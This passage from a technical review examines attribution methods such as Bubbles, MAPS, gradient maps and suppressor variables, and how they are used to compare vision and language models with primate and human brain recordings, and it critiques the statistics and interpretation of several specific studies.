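All these explanations assume that a model which predicts a neuron well relies on roughly the same image features as the neuron. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two models that predicted IT responses to natural images almost equally well. One used an ordinary ResNet-50 and the other a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks.

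For each recording site and model, they synthesised a series of images predicted to raise the response in regular steps by moving the images along the encoding axis, the direction in the network's feature space given by the readout weights. They showed the images to the same monkey the next day. The responses followed the predicted steps closely for the robust network and much less closely for the ordinary one. The robust network's images had stronger contours, such as face-like curves, while the ordinary network's images mostly had altered textures, such as fur-like patterns.

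This agrees with the retinal experiments by Goldin and colleagues, in which gradients distinguished between models more strictly than predicted responses did. It also qualifies the finding by Linsley and colleagues that adversarial training made no difference, because that finding concerned only predictions. The evidence is preliminary, though, because it comes from a conference abstract without effect sizes and compares only two networks.

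Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, examined whether a readout can also get a good score by exploiting the background of an image. One of the Brain-Score datasets shows objects in random poses on random backgrounds, which should prevent this. It also shows the same object in a standard pose on several backgrounds. Malhotra and Bowers fitted the readouts as usual, then tested them on 168 pairs of images. The network received the same image the monkey saw in the control condition, and the same object on a different background in the swap condition. For all four networks, the share of variance explained fell by more than half in the swap condition.

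Explained variance can fall by more than half when backgrounds are replaced, even if backgrounds account for less than half of the prediction. Suppose the predicted response is the sum of an object part and an independent background part, and the object part has a share p of the variance. Replacing the background removes the right background part and adds a wrong one, which multiplies the correlation by p and the explained variance by p². The explained variance falls by half when p is √0.5, or about 0.71, so backgrounds contribute about 29% of the variance in the predictions. On these assumptions, a larger fall means a larger contribution.

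Even 29% is a lot for a benchmark meant to measure object recognition. Background features could only help to predict held-out responses if those responses varied with the background, so this result doesn't show that the networks are wrong about IT. But a high score can't show that a network and IT recognise objects in the same way. Malhotra and Bowers add that the remaining predictivity may depend on other shortcuts, such as the object's texture. An attribution map for the encoding model could have suggested that its predictions depended on backgrounds, but swapping the backgrounds tests this without requiring a choice of attribution method or baseline.

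### Bubbles

To compare a classifier's map with human vision, researchers need a map for people too. They can't compute a gradient through a person, but they can hide parts of a picture and see whether the person still recognises it. Gosselin and Schyns introduced one such method, Bubbles, in 2001. It covers the picture except for a few randomly placed soft-edged holes, the bubbles. The experimenter then averages the masks from many trials, giving more weight to trials with correct answers. The method is closely related to reverse correlation and to RISE.

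Muzellec, Kashef Alghetaa and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, ran it on 40 photographs. Each mask had 20 bubbles, and the visibility of a pixel was

1 − Πₖ (1 − bₖ),

where bₖ is 1 at the centre of bubble k and falls off with distance. With 50 masks per photograph and 18 repetitions, this took about 36,000 trials. They then built new images that showed only the highest-scoring 5% to 50% of each picture, and collected roughly another 10,000 trials to test them.

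Participants saw an image for 100 milliseconds and chose which of two objects it contained. Muzellec and colleagues recorded the share of correct answers for each image, then correlated these shares between the masked and original images. This correlation, which they call consistency, is high if the images that were difficult when whole are also difficult when masked.

Higher accuracy does not always mean higher consistency. When the images showed only the object on a grey background, people were right 93% of the time, but consistency was only 0.38. With masks from Bubbles, accuracy was 83% and consistency was 0.56 at one of the cutoffs. People could usually name the object when it was shown alone, but the Bubbles masks better preserved the differences in difficulty between photographs.

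Bubbles has its own critics. Murray and Gold argued in 2004 that it can miss features that matter only in combination.

### Masking images with a network's map

*MAPS* (Masked Attribution-based Probing of Strategies) replaces the human map with one from a network. Muzellec and colleagues used 11 image classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers, and 12 versions of the common attribution methods.

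In the first comparison, maps from different methods on the same network differed far more than maps from the same method on separately trained copies. Part of this is to be expected, since some of the methods measure sensitivity and others measure contribution. The copies may also have been unusually alike. The paper says that only the final layer learned the task, while all the others kept their published weights. If the copies in this comparison were trained that way, they shared nearly everything that shapes a map.

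The next step was to find out which methods to trust. For each "target" network, they picked as "reference" the network whose accuracy on individual images was most similar. For each attribution method, they then

1. computed maps for both networks and measured how similar the maps were,
2. kept the pixels with the largest absolute credits in the reference network's map and turned the rest grey,
3. gave these masked images to both networks and correlated their scores across images.

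If the third step ranks the attribution methods in the same order as the first, researchers can use masked images to compare explanations even when the target is a person and has no map to inspect. With ResNet-50 as the target, the rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.70 at the best of 12 cutoffs for how many pixels to keep. With 12 methods and 12 independent cutoffs, the best correlation between unrelated rankings would average nearly 0.5. The real cutoffs are not independent, so the bias is smaller, but choosing the best one still makes 0.70 weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

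Averaged over pairs of networks, the correlation in the third step ranged only from 0.66 for deconvolution to 0.73 for a noise-averaged gradient, essentially SmoothGrad. The other ten methods, from lowest to highest, were noise-averaged deconvolution, feature ablation, feature permutation, occlusion, the plain gradient, GradientSHAP (a version of expected gradients), guided backpropagation, noise-averaged gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input.

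Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, even though it largely reconstructs the image and its maps hardly change when the weights are random. The ranking therefore measures something other than faithfulness. An edge detector would get the highest possible similarity in the first step, because it would produce the same map for both networks without using either. Its masks would also keep the outlines of objects, which both networks might recognise equally well. The test can show that an attribution picks out pixels useful to several systems, but not that a particular network relies on them.

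### People, monkeys and 40 photographs

For the comparison with people, Muzellec and colleagues used ConvNeXt, the network most consistent with human answers. They showed 56 participants the same 40 photographs, masked according to ConvNeXt's best-ranked and worst-ranked maps. The monkeys, however, saw only the original images, and the researchers compared their behaviour and IT recordings with a network's results on masked images.

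| Comparison | Who saw masked images | Result for the noise-averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|
| People on masked and original images | people | accuracy at least 0.84, consistency at least 0.40 |
| Network on masked images, people on originals | ConvNeXt | no significant difference from Bubbles |
| Network on masked images, two monkeys on originals | a network | closer than deconvolution (p = 0.019) |
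| Network on masked images, IT responses to originals | self-supervised ResNet-50 | closer than deconvolution (p = 0.017) |

The first row is the most direct evidence. People were right 84% of the time when they saw only 5% of the pixels, and accuracy was significantly higher than with Bubbles. Muzellec and colleagues say the maps also outperformed Bubbles on consistency, but the one-sided p-value was 0.07. At its lowest, consistency was hardly better than for images of the object alone.

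The higher accuracy could come from how the pixels are spread out, rather than from the network's map being closer to what people use. The top 5% of pixels in a gradient map may be scattered across the object, so a person can see its overall shape, while Bubbles shows a few connected blobs. A mask of randomly chosen pixels from within the object would help to separate these explanations.

The study used only 40 photographs, four in each of ten categories, which adds a good deal of uncertainty. A correlation of 0.40 over 40 images has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.10 to 0.63. Most of the tests compare methods across six cutoffs and treat these as separate observations, although each uses the same photographs. A non-significant difference from Bubbles therefore doesn't show that a method is equivalent to it. One p-value also looks wrong. For the difference between the best and worst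 methods in predicting human answers, the paper reports t = 1.888 with five degrees of freedom and p = 0.009, but that t-value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06 in a one-sided test or 0.12 in a two-sided test.

The account of the monkey experiment is also inconsistent. According to the text, the network whose masked-image results came closest to the monkeys' behaviour was a self-supervised ResNet-50, but according to the figure caption it was ConvNeXt. ResNet-50 seems more likely, because the paper selects it as the best match for the monkeys, and the text and caption agree on it for the IT recordings.

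A larger problem is that the last two rows cannot show whether the neurons rely on the same pixels as the network. If a mask leaves the network's features nearly unchanged, the network will predict IT responses to the original images about as well as before, even if the neurons rely on quite different pixels. The result is therefore a deletion test of the network, scored with neural data. To test the neurons, the experimenters would have to show the masked images to the monkeys and record the responses.

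Muzellec and colleagues estimate, however, that their method needs about 4,000 trials on the original images, compared with 36,000 to make the Bubbles maps. Needing fewer trials is a good reason to use the method to choose which masks to test on people.

### Maps and gradients as predictors of brain activity

Some recent studies use a network's map or gradient as the features φ(x) of an encoding model and measure how well the model predicts brain activity, rather than explaining a predicted response.

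Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four networks to write image captions, combining two kinds of image encoder (convolutional or transformer) with two kinds of text decoder (LSTM or transformer). Each network's attention map had 196 weights, one per image patch. They compared these maps with the gaze of 49 people, then used the maps to predict fMRI responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people viewed thousands of photographs.

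The LSTM decoders' agreement with human gaze was 81–89% of the agreement between two people, compared with 47–74% for the transformer decoders. But two people's gaze maps had a correlation of only about 0.25 to 0.27. The LSTM maps were also almost uniform, spreading attention over roughly 195 of the 196 patches. They scored well because the measure depends only on the order of the weights, so a tiny difference between patches counts as much as a large one.

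In the fMRI data, all the attention maps predicted responses better than chance. The amount of edges in each patch predicted responses better than the attention maps did in early visual cortex, but worse in higher areas. Prediction was weakest in parietal cortex, where Christian and colleagues had expected it to be strongest because that region helps to control attention. They point out that the people in the scanner kept their eyes still and did a memory task instead of describing the pictures. The maps may also predict responses in visual cortex mainly because they carry information about where the objects are.

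Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, asked whether the brain learns by something like backpropagation. They used gradients of the loss that a network minimises during training. Gradients from eight vision models predicted brain responses measured with fMRI and with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields with much finer timing than fMRI. Adding gradients to the network's activations improved the predictions, especially in higher visual areas.

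That alone is weak evidence for backpropagation in the brain, because a gradient is another function of the same image and may happen to contain useful visual information. The order of events is a better test, because backpropagation computes gradients from the deepest layer to the shallowest. In MEG, the gradients of all layers of DINOv3, the main model in the study, matched the brain best at the same moment. In fMRI, gradients from deep layers tended to match early visual areas and those from shallow layers higher areas, the reverse of the expected arrangement. Raugel and colleagues conclude that networks and brains may have similar representations but probably learn them differently.

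Researchers can also use gradients to test what an encoding model has learned about a whole brain region. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used a model that predicts fMRI responses across the cortex from video. For each of seven visual regions, they searched for a still image that raised the predicted response there while keeping it low elsewhere. This applies the search for a most exciting image to a region instead of a neuron.

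The images for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, contained small oriented edges, and those for V4, a later area, contained larger curves. The search produced eyes, noses and mouths for the fusiform face area, and streaks that looked like frozen movement for a region that responds to motion. For a region that responds to places, it produced only parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent decline to interpret as scenes. The regions were not always distinct, as the image made for V2 had a higher predicted response in V1 than in V2, and the one made for V3 had a higher predicted response in V4 than in V3.

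All these responses are predictions, and nobody showed the images to a person in a scanner. The model predicted a response of 0.339 in the face area for the synthetic image and 0.080 for a photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent take this fourfold difference as a sign that the search finds artificial super-stimuli, not typical faces. They also replaced one of the five face images in their main figure with the clearest face the procedure had produced, so the figure looks somewhat better than a typical run. The images are good evidence that the model has learned known differences between regions. To learn anything new about the regions, researchers would have to test the images on people, as Prince and colleagues tested theirs on a monkey.

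## Word attributions in language models and fMRI

Encoding models that use a language model's activations can predict part of what fMRI records while people read or listen to a story. Proietti and colleagues apply attribution to a fitted encoding model to find out which words it relies on. Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh, in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, use attributions as the encoding model's input instead of activations. They compute how much each word contributes to a language model's next-word predictions, then predict the fMRI signal from these attributions.

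| | Attributions explain the encoding model | Attributions predict the fMRI signal |
|---|---|---|
| Explained output | error in the predicted fMRI responses | score of the next word in the story |
| Predictors in the regression | activations, 8,192 numbers per scan | word credits, 60 numbers per scan |
| Result | a credit for each word | a brain score for each voxel |

### From the scanner back to the words

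Several studies have found that language models that predict the next word better also predict brain activity better, so next-word prediction could be the main reason that models align with the brain. Merlin and Toneva (2024), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, altered language models in two simple ways to separate the possible reasons, and concluded that other information matters too. Proietti and colleagues (ICML 2026) use attributions to study the same question. If next-word prediction were the whole explanation, the same words should matter for predicting the next word and for predicting brain activity.

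Their main dataset has eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* one word at a time. The procedure is to

1. give the language model each word together with the 639 words before it, and keep one layer's activations for the final word,
2. average these activations over the words shown during one scan, normally four,
3. join the averages from the previous four scans, to allow for the delay in the blood-oxygen signal,
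4. fit a ridge regression from the resulting 4 × 2,048 = 8,192 numbers to every voxel,
5. split the fitted weights into four blocks, one for each delay, and attach each block to the language model as a linear layer,
6. compute the squared error between predicted and recorded responses, averaged over voxels, and divide it among the tokens of the text.

The fifth step makes the calculation differentiable from the word embeddings to the voxels. A word can consist of several tokens and appear in several of the overlapping contexts, so its total credit is the sum of its credits across those tokens and contexts.

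For next-word prediction, they give the same language model one long text containing all the words in those contexts, then divide the loss on the following word. The main results use Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and 20 steps. They repeat the analysis with gradient × input and SmoothGrad.

They did this for five models with one to two billion parameters. Falcon3-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B are transformers, Mamba-1.4B is a state-space model (a design without attention), and Zamba2-1.2B combines the two. They divided each model's layers into early, middle and late groups, and picked the layer with the highest brain alignment from each. The brain-alignment attributions took more than 4,300 hours on a powerful graphics processor, compared with about 40 for next-word prediction, so their use of small models is understandable. They also repeated the main analyses on Gemma-7B and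 on a version of Gemma-2B trained to follow instructions.

### Overlap, centre of mass and spread

To compare the two tasks, Proietti and colleagues rank the words by credit and take the smallest set that holds a given share t of the total. If B is this set for brain alignment and N is the set for next-word prediction, their overlap is

IoU = |B ∩ N| / |B ∪ N|,

where IoU stands for "intersection over union". Two sets of ten words that share three have an overlap of 3/17, or about 0.18.

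The other two measures describe where the credit is. Let dᵢ be the distance of word i from the latest word, and aᵢ its credit. The centre of mass is the average distance, weighted by credit,

CoM = Σᵢ dᵢaᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ,

and the spread is the weighted standard deviation around it,

σ = √[Σᵢ aᵢ(dᵢ − CoM)² / Σᵢ aᵢ].

These measures need credits that are zero or positive, but all three attribution methods can produce negative ones. Proietti and colleagues assume that aᵢ ≥ 0 without explaining how they convert the signed credits. The choice of conversion affects the measures. Suppose three words at distances 0, 10 and 100 have credits of −4, 3 and −1 for the error. A negative credit means the word lowers the error, so the first and third words help the prediction and the second harms it.

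| Treatment of signs | Credits used | Centre of mass | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| absolute values | 4, 3, 1 | 16.25 | 32 |
| only words that raise the error | 0, 3, 0 | 10 | 0 |
| only words that lower the error | 4, 0, 1 | 20 | 40 |

Replacing negative credits with zero is common in attribution maps, but here it would remove the words that improve the prediction. Absolute values are the more likely choice, and the "important" words would then include those that make the prediction worse.

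### Explaining an error is not explaining a prediction

Attributing the model's error to words adds a second complication, because these credits also depend on the recorded response. A word can therefore get positive credit for one reader of a sentence and negative credit for another, even if the model predicts the same response for both.

Much of this variation is noise. If a voxel's predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with its recordings, they account for only about 4% of the variance, and most of the error is activity that the model doesn't predict. Some of the noise would cancel over many scans if the credits were signed, but it can't cancel when they are absolute values, so it makes words look important.

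The fifth step of the procedure may add to the problem. The encoding model predicts a response by adding the contributions from all four delays. But as Proietti and colleagues describe the attribution, they compare each block's prediction separately with the full recorded response. The credits would then explain errors that the complete model does not make. For example, if each of the four blocks predicts 1 and the recorded response is 4, each block alone is wrong by 3, although the complete model has no error.

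One alternative is to explain each voxel's predicted response, which doesn't involve the recorded noise. This would show which words drive the prediction, but not which ones make it accurate. Another is to explain the product of the recorded and predicted responses, both standardised over time. Brain alignment is the average of this product over scans, so the credits for the product would come closer to the study's goal of explaining alignment, though the recorded noise would still affect them.

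### Do brain alignment and next-word prediction use different words?

The sets of most important words overlap little. For thresholds up to 10% of the credit, the overlap was about 0.1 to 0.2, so two sets of equal size would share 18% to 33% of their words. Random sets of the same sizes overlapped less. At a threshold of 98%, the overlap rose above 0.8 because both sets contained nearly the whole text. The second dataset, in which nine people read autobiographical stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, showed the same pattern.

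The overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how consistent the brain-alignment credits are. Proietti and colleagues provide some evidence by repeating the analysis with contexts of 80 words instead of 640. The important words from the two versions had an overlap above 0.5 at every threshold for next-word prediction, but below 0.1 at all thresholds under 80% for brain alignment. So shortening the context changed the most important words for brain alignment more than switching the task to next-word prediction did.

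Proietti and colleagues take this as a sign that brain alignment uses context more flexibly, but it could equally mean that the credits are unstable. The comparison slightly disadvantages brain alignment if its credit lies further back, since the short contexts leave out the earlier words. But even within the last 80 words, the rank correlation was only about 0.44, against 0.8 for next-word prediction. Comparing credits from two halves of the recordings, or from different readers, would show how much overlap to expect if the two tasks used the same words.

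A masking test gives some support to the credits. Replacing the highest-scoring 1% of words with random words from the chapter more than doubled the next-word loss and reduced brain alignment almost to zero. Replacing more words lowered alignment little further. But alignment may have fallen so far simply because the encoding model takes its activations from the final word of each context, and the test replaces that word if its credit is high.

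### Syntax, meaning and position

The *Harry Potter* dataset labels each word with three kinds of features. Semantic features are based on which words appear near it in a large collection of texts, syntactic features give its part of speech and grammatical role, and discourse features mark things like characters, emotions and speech. Next-word prediction tended to rely on words with syntactic features. Brain alignment relied on syntactic features too, but also substantially on semantic and discourse features. At the 60% threshold, the words important for brain alignment covered about 33% of the semantic features, and those important for next-word prediction covered about 20%.

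Part of this difference comes from the sizes of the sets. The attributions for brain alignment were spread over more words in the middle and late layers, and a larger set of words contains more features of every kind. A random third of the words would cover about a third of the semantic features. Dividing each percentage by the share of words in the set would correct for this.

Credit for next-word prediction has a sharp peak at the most recent words and a second peak at the beginning of the text. Credit for brain alignment has a broader peak at the most recent words and a much weaker one at the beginning. With 80-word contexts, the recent peak covers about five words for next-word prediction and about twelve for brain alignment.

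The study's design could produce much of this by itself. Next-word prediction has one output at the end of one text. The encoding model uses activations from all the words in four scans (normally 16 words), each the final word of its own context. Attribution should therefore extend over about 16 recent words even if the language model used only the latest word of each context. The contexts also begin at 16 different words. If the language model gives special weight to the first token, as transformers with attention sinks do, the resulting attribution goes to one word in next-word prediction but is spread over 16 in brain alignment.

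Proietti and colleagues repeated the analysis with activations from one or two scans instead of four. They report that the low overlap, the differences in spread between layers and the stronger semantic credit remained, but don't list the positional profiles among the stable results. Adding up the next-word credits over the same 16 positions would be a simple way to make the tasks more comparable.

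The attribution method also changed one of the results. For Llama-3.2-1B, the brain-alignment credits on the *Harry Potter* chapter rose and fell, with separate peaks far back in the text. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients both produced this pattern, but SmoothGrad did not. The pattern was also absent with 80-word contexts, on the Moth stories, and in Qwen2-1.5B, a model with a similar architecture. Someone who had used only gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on the *Harry Potter* chapter might have concluded that Llama uses context in an unusual way. These two methods don't independently confirm each other, because both multiply a gradient by the embedding.

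### Ten numbers per word

In the second design, the attributions explain only the language model. They enter the encoding model as its features φ(x), and a good brain score means that they are linearly related to the blood-oxygen signal over the course of the story.

In 2022, Lamarre and colleagues averaged the attention weights that each word received in every head of a language model and used these averages to predict fMRI responses. The same year, Russo and colleagues found that saliency scores from GPT-2, an early language model, could also predict brain activity. Rahimi and colleagues extended this work to more methods and models in 2025, and substantially revised their paper in 2026.

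The revised study uses recordings of 147 people listening to stories, with a scan every 1.5 seconds. The language models are GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2, the largest of which has seven billion parameters. A window of ten words moves through the story one word at a time. For each window, Rahimi and colleagues explain the model's score for the actual next word by giving each word in the window a credit. Each word therefore gets ten credits, one for each position in the window. They add up the credits of the words in each scan, with a separate sum for each position. The ten sums from the current scan and from each of the five before it make 60 predictors per voxel.

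Rahimi and colleagues compared four attribution methods. Gradient norm, which adds up the absolute values of a token's derivatives, and gradient × input had significantly higher brain scores than Integrated Gradients and erasure. The scores were highest, at about 60% of the noise ceiling, in Heschl's gyrus and the neighbouring sulcus, which contain the primary auditory cortex. To estimate the ceiling, they correlated each person's responses with the average of the whole group, including that person. This raises the ceiling and makes the percentages slightly conservative.

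It is suspicious that credits for predicting words should work best in a region that responds to sound of any kind. The credits for gradient norm and gradient × input are never negative, so adding them up gives larger numbers when the speaker talks faster. Rahimi and colleagues therefore fitted a model with 130 acoustic features, consisting of the sound's energy in 128 frequency bands, its overall loudness and the number of words per scan. They then added the attributions and calculated

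unique variance = R²(acoustic features and attributions) − R²(acoustic features).

The attributions explained significant unique variance in auditory cortex and in higher language regions, which is good evidence that they contain more than word rate and loudness. But the control doesn't include word frequency or part of speech. Interjections had the highest attributions, and prepositions and similar words had the lowest, so part-of-speech labels might explain the same variance without a language model.

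The content words, such as nouns and adjectives, generally had higher credits than the function words. This fits poorly with the finding by Proietti and colleagues that next-word prediction favours syntax. Nouns also have grammatical roles, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they make it doubtful that the models' next-word predictions depend mainly on grammar.

Rahimi and colleagues also compared the attributions with a layer's activations and with attention weights processed using Lamarre and colleagues' method. The attributions scored higher than both in auditory cortex, even though they provide only ten numbers per word and GPT-2's activations provide 768. Reducing the activations to 20 components did not remove this advantage. Activations scored higher in the inferior frontal and angular gyri, which help combine the meanings of words. This comparison did not include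 the acoustic control, so the attributions could still have scored higher in auditory cortex because they track word rate better.

### Why the last layer counts words

Rahimi and colleagues also calculated conductance for the feed-forward part of each layer, again with ten numbers per word. The early layers distinguished between kinds of words, and one of these layers tended to be the best predictor for voxels in auditory regions. The last layer was the best predictor for many voxels in every language region, including auditory cortex.

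The last layer's conductance contains almost no information about language. A feed-forward layer processes each position in the text separately, and the model predicts the next word from the final position only. After the last feed-forward layer, nothing can carry information from an earlier position to the final one. The derivative of the output with respect to any unit at an earlier position is therefore zero, and so is its conductance. If the credits in each window are scaled to add up to 1, the latest word gets all of it:

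(0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1).

Every word has the same ten numbers, whatever it means. Adding them up over a scan with n words gives

(0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, n),

which is the word rate. Rahimi and colleagues derive this themselves, and say that the concentration on the latest word may partly reflect the architecture. For this part of the network it follows entirely from the architecture, so an untrained model would have the same last-layer predictors. They did not repeat the acoustic control for the separate layers.

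This affects another of their results. They defined a layer's importance as the share of words for which it had the highest conductance, and compared it with the share of voxels that preferred the layer. The two shares had correlations of 0.87 for GPT-2, 0.84 for Phi-2 and 0.91 for Llama 2, which seems to show that the layers most useful for next-word prediction are also the most brain-like.

But both shares are high for early and late layers and low in between, so a correlation across layers is almost guaranteed. The last layer is important by this definition because all its credit goes to the latest word, and many voxels prefer it because they follow the word rate. Leaving out this layer hardly changed the correlation for Llama 2, so the layer is not the only cause. When Rahimi and colleagues left out the first three and last three layers, the correlation fell to 0.57 for Llama 2 and to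 0.45 for Phi-2, which was no longer significant. The remaining relationship may be real, but it is much weaker than the original correlations of 0.84 to 0.91.

### Credits that depend on later words

A word's ten credits measure how much it contributed to the predictions of later words. If a story contains "umbrella" and, eight words later, "rain", one of the credits for "umbrella" measures its contribution to the score for "rain". That credit would be different if the story had continued with "sun". But Rahimi and colleagues assign all ten credits to the moment when the listener hears "umbrella", so the predictors for that moment contain information about up to ten words the listener has not yet heard.

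They cite research on how the brain anticipates words to justify the window's length, and say that ten words take about one second. But their figures for the stories give about two to three words per second, so ten words take three to four and a half seconds, or two to three scans.

This makes the comparison with activations harder to interpret. Activations depend only on the current and earlier words, so the attributions may have an advantage because they contain information about the words that come next. This information could help to predict brain activity if listeners anticipate those words, but it could also help simply because neighbouring parts of a story resemble each other. Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish these possibilities. A direct check would be to move each credit to the time of the word whose prediction it explains, so that every predictor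 depends only on what the listener has heard.

### What changed between the versions

The 2025 version of the paper made broader claims. It claimed that attributions from early layers matched the early stages of language processing in the brain and those from later layers matched more advanced stages. It also presented the work as a way for AI and neuroscience to inform each other.

The revision still finds that early layers best predict auditory regions, but it attributes much of the late layers' success to position. It also tests whether the layers' sensitivity to word types could explain the differences between brain regions. In GPT-2, the average sensitivity of the early layers that best predicted voxels fell from auditory to higher regions, as expected. Llama 2 showed no consistent direction, and Phi-2 showed the reverse order. Rahimi and colleagues therefore consider this explanation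 supported for GPT-2 but unresolved for the other two models. These narrower claims are more convincing, and they came from examining what the predictors contained as well as how well they predicted.

### Can brain alignment rank attribution methods?

Rahimi and colleagues suggest that brain recordings could help to assess attribution methods. Brain recordings give evidence from outside the model, and a listener in a scanner can't favour the method that matches her expectations, as a person judging explanations can. The ranking of methods by Rahimi and colleagues also agrees in part with ablation tests by Liu and colleagues, in which gradient × input did better than Integrated Gradients on LLaMA models.

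An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model's output depends on, regardless of how the brain responds. A faithful attribution should therefore have a low brain score if the model predicts words in a way that no human brain does, and an unfaithful one can have a high score if it happens to correlate with something the brain responds to. The last layer's conductance is close to an example of the second case. It is mathematically correct, but its success at predicting voxels across the language regions comes from counting words, so that success can't show that conductance explains the model better than another method would.

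The comparison of the four methods also varied the output being explained. Rahimi and colleagues explained the next word's raw score with the three gradient-based methods, but its probability with erasure. Suppose that removing a word halves the probability of the next word. If that probability was 0.9, the removed word's credit is 0.45, but if it was 0.001, the credit is 0.0005, which is 900 times smaller. A few predictable words can therefore dominate the erasure credits, which may make the credits poor predictors of a continuous brain signal. If erasure explained the logarithm of the probability instead, both credits would be the same size.

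Another disadvantage for Integrated Gradients was that Rahimi and colleagues added up the absolute values of its credits over the dimensions of each embedding, which removes the signs, so completeness no longer holds. Its low score therefore applies to this version of the method, with this baseline, and doesn't show that the signed credits would do badly.

A single score also doesn't show why a method did well. *Back to the Feature* makes this criticism of brain alignment in general, and examines which dimensions of a language model's embeddings contribute to predictions of recordings from electrodes on the brain. An equivalent analysis of attributions would test the ten positions separately and repeat the analysis with a randomly initialised language model. If the random model's attributions predicted brain activity nearly as well, the score would mostly reflect the timing and identity of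 the words, and a ranking based on it would provide little information about explanations.

The 2026 version accepts much of this. Rahimi and colleagues now propose brain alignment as additional evidence about what an attribution contains, not as a standalone measure of its quality. They leave open whether faithful methods tend to have higher brain scores. To find out, researchers could rank many methods by how much the next word's log-probability falls when they remove the highest-scoring words, and compare that ranking with the one by brain alignment. Four methods are too few because they can be ordered in only 24 ways, so even a perfect match between the two rankings would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

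## From an explanation of the model to a claim about the brain

An attribution can describe a model of the brain correctly and still lead to a false conclusion about the brain. The model only has to predict well, which it can do by cancelling noise, following the timing of the experiment, or using a stimulus feature that is correlated with the one the brain responds to. The problem is easiest to see in decoding models, where it arises even if the model is linear and the data are unlimited.

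### A channel without a signal

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two recording channels. Channel 1 records a brain signal s together with noise d, such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 records only the noise:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

The best decoder, ŝ = x₁ − x₂ = s, subtracts the noise. Its weights are (1, −1), so channel 2, which carries no signal, gets as much weight as channel 1.

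Attribution methods also give channel 2 a lot of credit. When s = 1 and d = 3, the channels measure 4 and 3. With a baseline of zero, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give (4, −3), which sums to the output of 1. The methods agree because the decoder is linear, and they describe the decoder correctly. But a neuroscientist who plotted these values on a map of the head would place three sevenths of the absolute credit at a site the signal never reaches.

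To find where the signal is, Haufe and colleagues multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, Σ. If s and d are independent and each has a variance of 1, the channels have variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1. Then

a = Σw = (2·1 + 1·(−1), 1·1 + 1·(−1)) = (1, 0).

The vector a is the activation pattern. Each entry is the covariance between one channel and the decoder's output, so a channel that doesn't vary with the decoded signal gets zero. The weights, by contrast, act as a filter that has to both amplify the signal and cancel the noise, and a single weight doesn't show which of the two it does.

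A channel without signal can even get the largest weight. In another of their examples, two experimental conditions differ only in channel 1, which has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, compared with 0.04 for channel 2. The best linear decoder gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition. Keeping only the top-ranked channels would therefore keep the wrong one. Similarly, a decoder that subtracts the activity before a stimulus from the activity after it gives weight to both periods, which could be misread as a brain response before the stimulus.

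The activation pattern also has limits: it applies only to linear decoders, and its quality depends on the signal the decoder extracts. For an ordinary least-squares decoder, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each channel with the target, which a researcher can calculate without training a decoder. The decoder still shows how accurately the channels together predict the target.

Researchers still use the transformation, for example in *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* recommends it only for interpretation, because the transformed model may not predict responses to new stimuli well.

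### Suppressor variables

Channel 2 is a suppressor variable, which means that it has no statistical association with the target but improves the prediction when combined with other variables. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out which attribution methods give credit to one. They used two features, of which only x₁ differs between the classes, and normally distributed noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. The weights of the best linear classifier have the ratio

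w₂/w₁ = −c·s₁/s₂,

so the suppressor gets no weight only if the noise in the two features is uncorrelated.

The gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME, and marginal and conditional SHAP gave credit to the suppressor, but activation patterns gave it none. (The paper's formula for Integrated Gradients contains squared inputs, which is wrong for a linear model, but the correct credit, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), isn't zero either.) The table shows several of these measures for the two-channel decoder at (4, 3), assuming s and d are normally distributed.

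| Measure | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, marginal Shapley values | 4 | −3 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Rise in squared error when the channel is set to zero | 2 | 1 |
| Average output, given only this channel's value | 2 | 0 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

The last two measures give channel 2 zero because they relate each channel to the output separately. Conditional Shapley values also use the data's correlations, but they average over the orders in which the channels can be added, including the one where channel 1 comes first. In that order, channel 2 gets credit because it helps to separate the signal from the noise once channel 1 is known.

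*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same weakness in a larger benchmark, where many popular methods performed poorly. All these results are for linear data, and Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear what importance should mean when features interact.

Their criticism relies on defining a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. That definition is reasonable for studying the brain, but it doesn't test whether an attribution is faithful. The decoder does depend on channel 2, since setting that channel to zero raises its mean squared error from 0 to 1. A map that attributed nothing to channel 2 would mislead an engineer who wanted to know what happens if that electrode falls off.

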